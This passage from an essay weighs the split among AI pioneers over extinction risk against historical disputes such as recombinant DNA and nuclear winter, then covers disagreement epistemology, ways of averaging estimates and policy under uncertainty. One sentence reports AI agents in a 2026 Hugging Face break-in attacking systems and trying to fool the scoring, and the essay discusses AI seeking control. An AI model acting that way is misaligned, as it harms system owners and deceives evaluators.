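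Rutherford's story is relevant to Ng's demand for a plausible route to extinction. When Rutherford gave his speech, and for five years afterwards, nobody could have described a workable route to an atomic bomb, though one existed. But people have also failed to find routes to perpetual motion and to turning lead into gold with chemicals, because none exist. The lack of a known route is a reason for doubt, though a weaker one when the technology is new and changing quickly.

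### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in some animals, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone some kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or joining their DNA to that of tumour viruses. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Biologists seem to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at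 Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments.

Watson now opposed the restrictions and said publicly that he regretted signing the letter. Another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, also opposed them, and in 1977 Cohen complained that people were treating hypothetical dangers as real ones. But the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson find the structure of DNA, thought the rules were far too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of Harvard's research for months.

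Experiments calmed the argument. Researchers found that the strain of bacteria used in laboratories, which had lived in test tubes for decades, survived badly in the human gut. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at the National Institutes of Health tested the original fear more directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. The government began relaxing its rules in 1978. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, wrote twenty years after the meeting that the technique had caused no documented harm to public health.

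Watson was therefore right about the danger, at least for these experiments. That doesn't make the letter a mistake, because in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured people, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the climate after a nuclear war. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would let little sunlight reach the ground, and that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others, including Sagan, wrote that human extinction could not be ruled out.

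Most of Turco's team were atmospheric scientists, and Sagan had studied dust storms on Mars. But their simple model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or heat from the oceans. They acknowledged that oceans would lessen the cold. Some early critics, such as Teller, supported nuclear weapons and had political reasons to dislike the result.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had no such motive. They were climate scientists, and by 1986 they had used a three-dimensional model with winds and oceans to estimate that summer temperatures on land would drop by about 10 to 15°C after a nuclear war. This would still ruin harvests, but they wrote that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". People began to call the milder prediction "nuclear autumn". In 1990 Turco, Sagan and their colleagues published milder figures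 of their own.

The coldest predictions of 1983 were wrong, but the general warning still has scientific support, and the dispute continues. Since 2007, some of the original team and other researchers have used newer models to argue that smoke would stay in the upper atmosphere for years. In 2022 one group estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, have studied a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and calculated that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere than other researchers had estimated.

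### The seven cases side by side

Here are the seven claims with the five features of the fringe pattern, judged at the date in the first column.

| Claim | Most of the field rejects it | Defenders lack standing | Rejection followed examination | Failed tests, or nothing counts against it | Journals and institutions treat it as closed | Was it right? | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
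| High-dose vitamin C prevents colds and treats cancer (1985) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely wrong | About 15 years |
| Cold fusion (1994) | Yes | No | Yes, but hastily | Yes | Mostly | Probably wrong | Months for most physicists |
| HIV does not cause AIDS (1997) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong | About 10 years |
| Continental drift (1930s) | Mainly in the US | Partly | Yes | Only Wegener's forces failed | No | Right | About 55 years |
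| Atomic energy is usable (1933) | Mostly | Partly | No | No | No | Right | 9 years |
| Recombinant DNA may be dangerous (1974) | No | No | No | Not yet | No | Mostly wrong for these experiments | About 5 years |
| Nuclear winter (1983) | No | No | No | Not yet | No | Strongest version wrong | Still disputed |

The three claims that stayed fringe had nearly all the features of fringe science, but their defenders did not have low standing. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist and Duesberg a distinguished virologist, so expertise in the relevant subject doesn't guarantee that a scientist is right. The warnings about recombinant DNA and nuclear winter had none of the features when they first appeared, yet later work undermined the recombinant DNA warning and weakened the nuclear winter one.

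### Which case is most like the AI split?

The dispute over recombinant DNA is the closest precedent. Some of the technology's inventors warned about it before any accident had happened, and governments paid attention, though equally eminent colleagues thought the warning was exaggerated. Scientists changed their minds in both disputes, but in opposite directions. Watson signed the recombinant DNA warning and later regretted it, while Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI after dismissing the danger for years.

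The biggest difference is that biologists could test much of what they feared. Martin and Rowe could put a real tumour virus into real bacteria, give them to mice and count the infections. They could learn something about people from the result because a mouse's body works in roughly the same way. AI researchers can run experiments on today's systems, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an accidental experiment. But Hinton and Bengio fear a system much more capable than today's, and a safe result from a weaker system may not carry over to a stronger one. Unlike bacteria, which don't know when they are in an experiment, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to fool the scoring.

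Nuclear winter is a better match for the size of the danger, since some of its proponents also warned of extinction. As with AI, nobody could safely test the whole prediction, but scientists could measure how much sunlight soot absorbs, watch how smoke from large forest fires rises, and compare their models with the cooling after volcanic eruptions. When Thompson and Schneider added winds and oceans to the modelling, the predicted cold became milder, and Turco's team eventually moved partway towards their view. AI researchers have no comparable equations for predicting a superintelligent system's goals. In the forecasting experiments of 2022 and 2023, people argued about AI for weeks or months and hardly changed their views.

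Biologists also found it much easier to pause. They were a small profession, mostly working at universities, and they gave up only a few kinds of experiment for several months. AI companies have spent enormous sums and are racing each other. Acting on the AI warning would mean giving up more than the biologists did, even if the warning turned out to be as exaggerated as the one about DNA. But if it turned out to be right, there might be nothing like the weakened bacteria to limit the damage.

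### Why the cases give no base rate

Two of the seven claims, continental drift and atomic energy, turned out to be right, but that doesn't mean an embattled expert has about a 30% chance of being right. The seven cases are all famous, and several are famous because of how they ended. Few people would quote Rutherford's "moonshine" if atomic energy had proved useless, and few outside geology would have heard of Wegener if continental drift had been wrong.

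Suppose, to use invented numbers, that scientists fought over 1,000 unpopular claims and 50 were true. People remember 40 of the true claims, because they make good stories, and only 20 of the false ones, mostly those backed by a Nobel laureate. Two-thirds of the remembered claims are then true, compared with 5% of all the claims.

It is also hard to say which warnings were right. No nuclear war has happened since 1983, so nobody has seen whether the smoke would block out the sun. Sometimes people act on a warning and prevent the harm, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. Partial successes also require a judgement, such as whether the half a day that vitamin C takes off a cold counts in Pauling's favour.

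A fair sample of past disputes would have to be chosen without regard to their outcomes. A historian could take every dispute over a new danger in the leading journals of, say, 1960, keep those with eminent people on both sides, and then look up how each turned out. Nobody seems to have done this. People who argue about AI usually choose a case for how it ended, so those who fear extinction cite Szilard and skeptics cite false alarms.

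Seven cases would be too few to estimate the success rate even if they were a random sample, because two successes in seven are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 71%.

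## What should an outsider conclude when the top experts split?

History gives no usable base rate for warnings like this one, and few people have the training to check the technical arguments themselves. Many take a shortcut. They hear that AI might wipe out humanity, assume that experts have dismissed the idea, and think no more about it. The reasoning behind the shortcut runs as follows:

1. An outsider may set aside, without examining it, any claim that the relevant field rejects outright.
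2. AI researchers reject the extinction warning outright.
3. So an outsider may set the extinction warning aside without examining it.

### Which premise fails?

The first premise is reasonable, because nobody has time to investigate every strange theory. The philosopher David Christensen defends a similar principle, Minimal Humility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) quotes. Suppose a man thinks casually about a claim for ten minutes and decides it's true, then learns that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have thought hard about it and have independently and unanimously decided it's false. He should change his mind. And if their verdict would outweigh anything he could work out in ten minutes, he may as well accept it without thinking the claim through himself first.

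This rule sometimes leads to mistakes. Anyone who followed it in 1900 would have ignored the correct theory that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. But an outsider who looked into every rejected claim would waste a lot of time and probably end up believing some of the false ones.

The split among the pioneers counts against the second premise. It's hard to say that AI researchers reject the warning outright when two of the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning defend it. The surveys also count against the premise.

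Without that premise the shortcut fails, but this doesn't show that the warning is true. Suppose a film producer ignores a script because she has heard that every other studio turned it down. She then finds out that two of the three best producers in town wanted to buy it. Now she has a reason to read the script, but she still doesn't know whether it's any good.

The shortcut wouldn't give outsiders a reason to stop worrying even if it also let them set aside any claim that divides the leading experts. They could then ignore the extinction warning again, but they would also have to set aside the view that the risk is near zero, because it divides the same experts.

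### How far does the split shift the odds?

The split makes it more likely that the warning is part of a live controversy rather than fringe science, and Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much more likely. Nobody has counted how often the leaders of a field split over each kind of claim, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose they split over 5% of fringe claims and 50% of live controversies. A split is then ten times as likely in a live controversy, so an outsider who learns of one should multiply her odds that the warning is a live controversy by ten. If she started at a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, her new odds are 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

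Other inputs give very different results:

| Starting chance of a live controversy | Splits among fringe claims | Splits among live controversies | Odds multiply by | Chance after learning of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 10 | 53% |
| 1% | 5% | 50% | 10 | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 50% | 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |

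How often leaders split over fringe claims depends heavily on what counts as a split. If one Nobel laureate backing a claim were enough, leaders might split over fringe claims as often as over real controversies, and a split would be no evidence at all. A split as even as the one over AI is surely much rarer among fringe claims. But journalists are more likely to cover a strange claim if famous people back it, so splits are probably more common among the fringe claims outsiders have heard of than among fringe claims in general, which makes the multiplier smaller.

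The split raises the chance that the warning is true much less than it raises the chance that the warning is a live controversy, so it gives an outsider a good reason to look into the warning but only a weak reason to believe it. ("True" here means that the risk is too large to ignore, not that extinction will happen.) Suppose that 2% of fringe claims and 20% of claims in live controversies are true. The outsider in the first row should then give the warning about a 4% chance of being true before learning of the split and about an 11% chance afterwards.

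### When equals disagree

An outsider who looks into the warning will find able people on both sides and must decide how much weight to give each. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler problem, in which two people equally likely to be right discover that they disagree.

The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. (They should compromise on how confident to be in each answer, not settle on $44.) One could discount the other's answer for a reason independent of the disagreement, such as how much wine she has drunk, but not merely because it differs from his own. The philosopher Adam Elga also defends this position,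 known as conciliation.

Hinton seems to have done something similar with his own estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign site, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. He has explained that he usually says 10 to 20% to allow for the opinions of less worried colleagues.

Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that conciliation ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose the evidence for some claim supports a confidence of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that 80% is a reasonable view, since both of them badly misjudged the evidence. Christensen replies that they responded sensibly to the disagreement, even though their new belief still contains the old mistake. This is a fair distinction,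 but conciliation still doesn't correct a mistake that both people made.

Conciliation also seems to undermine itself, because excellent philosophers reject it. Christensen told the philosophy site 3:16 AM that their disagreement made him less confident in the view, though he joked that he was probably still a bit more confident than it allowed.

In 2005 Kelly defended a steadfast view, on which a person can reasonably keep a belief after learning that an equal rejects it. He argued that the two opinions cancel out, leaving the original evidence, so whoever judged that evidence correctly may keep their belief. But both people think they judged it correctly. On this view, a person with good evidence could also keep a belief that every other expert in the world rejects, which many philosophers find implausible.

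Kelly later moved to a position between the two, the total evidence view, on which both the original evidence and other people's opinions count. Critics answer with the case of a logician who makes a subtle mistake in a proof. A capable colleague checks the proof and misses the mistake too. The logician seems entitled to be quite confident in the result, even though the proof doesn't support it at all. So opinions can outweigh the evidence behind them, and an outsider can't tell from Kelly's later view when this happens.

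Perhaps the gap between Hinton and Ng is so wide that neither should treat the other as an equal. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4. She thinks it would be absurd to compromise with him, because the sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with him. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10 million might see a 10% estimate the same way.

Christensen has a good reply to this. A man and his friend each check her lottery ticket, one of a million, by adding up some numbers printed on it. He finds that it has lost, but she shouts that she has won. He had excellent reason to expect a losing ticket, but he shouldn't conclude that she can't add. A very low starting probability therefore isn't enough to dismiss a competent person who disagrees. Still, the friend has compared her ticket with the winning number, while Hinton hasn't seen the future,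 so his word can't justify nearly as large a change in belief as hers.

The quarrel between these views matters less for an outsider than for the pioneers, because she has no expert judgment of her own to be steadfast about, and Goldman's tests for choosing between experts gave no clear winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her position to guessing which of two people is heavier. They almost certainly don't weigh exactly the same, but someone who can't tell which is heavier should act much as if they did. Kelly's point still applies to any part of the evidence she can judge for herself. For instance, she can notice without a computer science degree that Ng's estimate leaves out extinction by an engineered virus that a person releases on purpose.

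### Averaging Hinton and Ng

Averaging two experts' estimates is an obvious way to treat them equally, but when the estimates are as far apart as Hinton's and Ng's, the result depends largely on which kind of average you use.

The arithmetic mean of 10% and one in 10 million is about 5%. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11, and one in 10 million means odds of about 0.0000001. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0001, or a probability of about 0.01%, which is almost 500 times smaller than the arithmetic mean.

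| First estimate | Second estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hinton) | 1 in 10 million (Ng) | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 1 in 10 million | 25% | 0.03% |

Someone who takes the arithmetic mean is treating Hinton and Ng as equally likely to be right. The result is about half of Hinton's estimate, because Ng's is too small to matter much. Even if she thought there was only a 1% chance that Hinton was right and a 99% chance that Ng was, her estimate would be 0.1%, which is 10,000 times Ng's. To end up anywhere near Ng's estimate, she has to be almost certain that Hinton is wrong.

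The geometric mean makes sense if both people are estimating the same thing and tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction. Suppose a pond holds a million litres, and one person guesses 10,000 while another guesses 100 million. Each is off by a factor of 100, so the geometric mean is exactly right, while the arithmetic mean is about 50 times too high. But a tiny answer has an enormous influence on the geometric mean. A single zero makes the average for the whole group zero, and a quarter of respondents in AI Impacts' 2022 survey answered zero.

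The arithmetic mean probably suits this case better, because Hinton and Ng disagree about whether AI systems would seek control and whether anyone could stop them. Their estimates aren't just noisy measurements of the same quantity. But the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since the most alarmed person dominates it. If the outsider gave a cult leader just a 5% chance of being right, his certainty that the world will end could raise the average to 5%. Whichever average she chooses, she still has to decide whom to take seriously and how much.

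The result also depends on what she averages. Hinton's 10% is equivalent to about 46% at each of Ng's three steps. If she takes the arithmetic mean at each step and then multiplies the three means, she gets about 1.3% instead of 5%.

She also can't easily include the other two pioneers. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Bengio as giving a probability of about 20% in 2023, but for a catastrophic outcome, which may not mean extinction. Axios reports that LeCun considers any number a wild guess, though he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If she counted LeCun as zero and Bengio as 20%, the arithmetic mean for all four would be 7.5% and the geometric mean would be zero.

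In his Senate statement, Ng argued against averaging people's opinions at all and wanted researchers to study each step towards a disaster. This seems right where researchers have evidence about a step, such as how well countries guard nuclear weapons. But for steps that depend on machines nobody has built yet, they would still be collecting opinions.

### Do more opinions help?

Asking many more experts works well only if they reach their views separately. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an expert is four times as likely to warn of a danger if it's real as if it isn't. If three experts investigate on their own and all give the warning, the odds that the danger is real should rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If one investigates and the other two repeat what he told them, the odds should rise by only a factor of four.

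Most real cases are somewhere in between, and statisticians have a formula for them. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* opinions is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging the opinions of a hundred experts, or even a million, is about as reliable as averaging five independent ones.

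Language models are an extreme example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers.

Kauk thinks the models probably agree because they are repeating what people have written. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Hinton's figure had also been around for years. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he first put the odds of a catastrophe at about 10% in 2023. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 would amount to about two independent opinions. A person therefore learns very little about the risk from finding that several chatbots agree.

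The experts' opinions also overlap. Hinton and Bengio influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. On the other side, Ng told the Senate that today's AI is already good at avoiding accidental harm, and he credited this point to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. An outsider who counted all three separately would count the same argument more than once. LeCun and Ng are somewhat more independent of each other, because they reject the warning for different reasons.

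### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. She can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They count thousands of small impacts, work out how often large ones should happen, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so a forecaster can only offer her own judgment and ask people to trust it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI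 experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record wouldn't help much. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. The second forecaster overstates those events' probability 10,000-fold, but showing this reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

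This is a strong objection to treating any of the numbers as a measurement, though Hinton doesn't present his as one. It applies at least as much to Ng's one in 10 million, which also has no past cases or theory behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on estimates that are too high. They say this is fair because people who use high estimates to justify restrictions on everyone else owe the public an explanation.

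Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of extinction risk and would help even if that risk were negligible. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are nothing like a separate species.

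Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this approach further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and institutions change. They treat alignment as one of several defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

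An outsider can learn more from repeated tests like these than from another guess about extinction, because the results can come out either way. Resilience is also useful whoever turns out to be right. Fast vaccine production would help against an engineered virus whether a terrorist or a rogue AI released it. It would help much less against a system that could anticipate and work around people's defences, which is the case that worries Hinton and Bengio most.

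### Is doing nothing neutral?

Critics of this position reply that governments can't avoid relying on an estimate, because doing nothing is also a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication would be better for a patient. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but if she spends days thinking it over, she has in effect decided against surgery for now.

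A government's decision about a safety programme can imply an estimate of extinction risk, even if no official writes one down. Suppose a programme would cost the United States $10 billion and halve the risk. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so 340 million lives come to $3,400 trillion. The programme is then worth its cost if the risk is above about one in 170,000. A government that turns it down on cost grounds is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

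Ng's estimate is low enough to justify turning the programme down, but Hinton's estimate and both averages of the two are far too high to justify that. Now suppose the only way to halve the risk is a long pause in AI development that would cost $10 trillion. The pause is worth it if the risk is above about 0.6%, so it is justified at the arithmetic mean of 5% but far from justified at the geometric mean of 0.01%. An outsider could therefore support the cheap programme without choosing between the averages, but she couldn't decide about the pause without choosing one.

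The example assumes that a policy would halve the risk. But as a reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, an estimate of the total risk doesn't show how much a particular policy would reduce it. A pause might achieve nothing if other countries carried on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust this kind of calculation, because multiplying billions of lives by even a 1% risk can seem to justify almost anything. They could say that a government that refuses to restrict people without good evidence is following a principle about freedom rather than estimating a risk. That position is consistent, so inaction doesn't always depend on an unstated estimate of the risk.

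But they also forecast that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Another reader asked how they could be so confident in that forecast if forecasts on this subject are so unreliable. The same reader agreed that policies should be useful even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also be useful if it turns out to be high.
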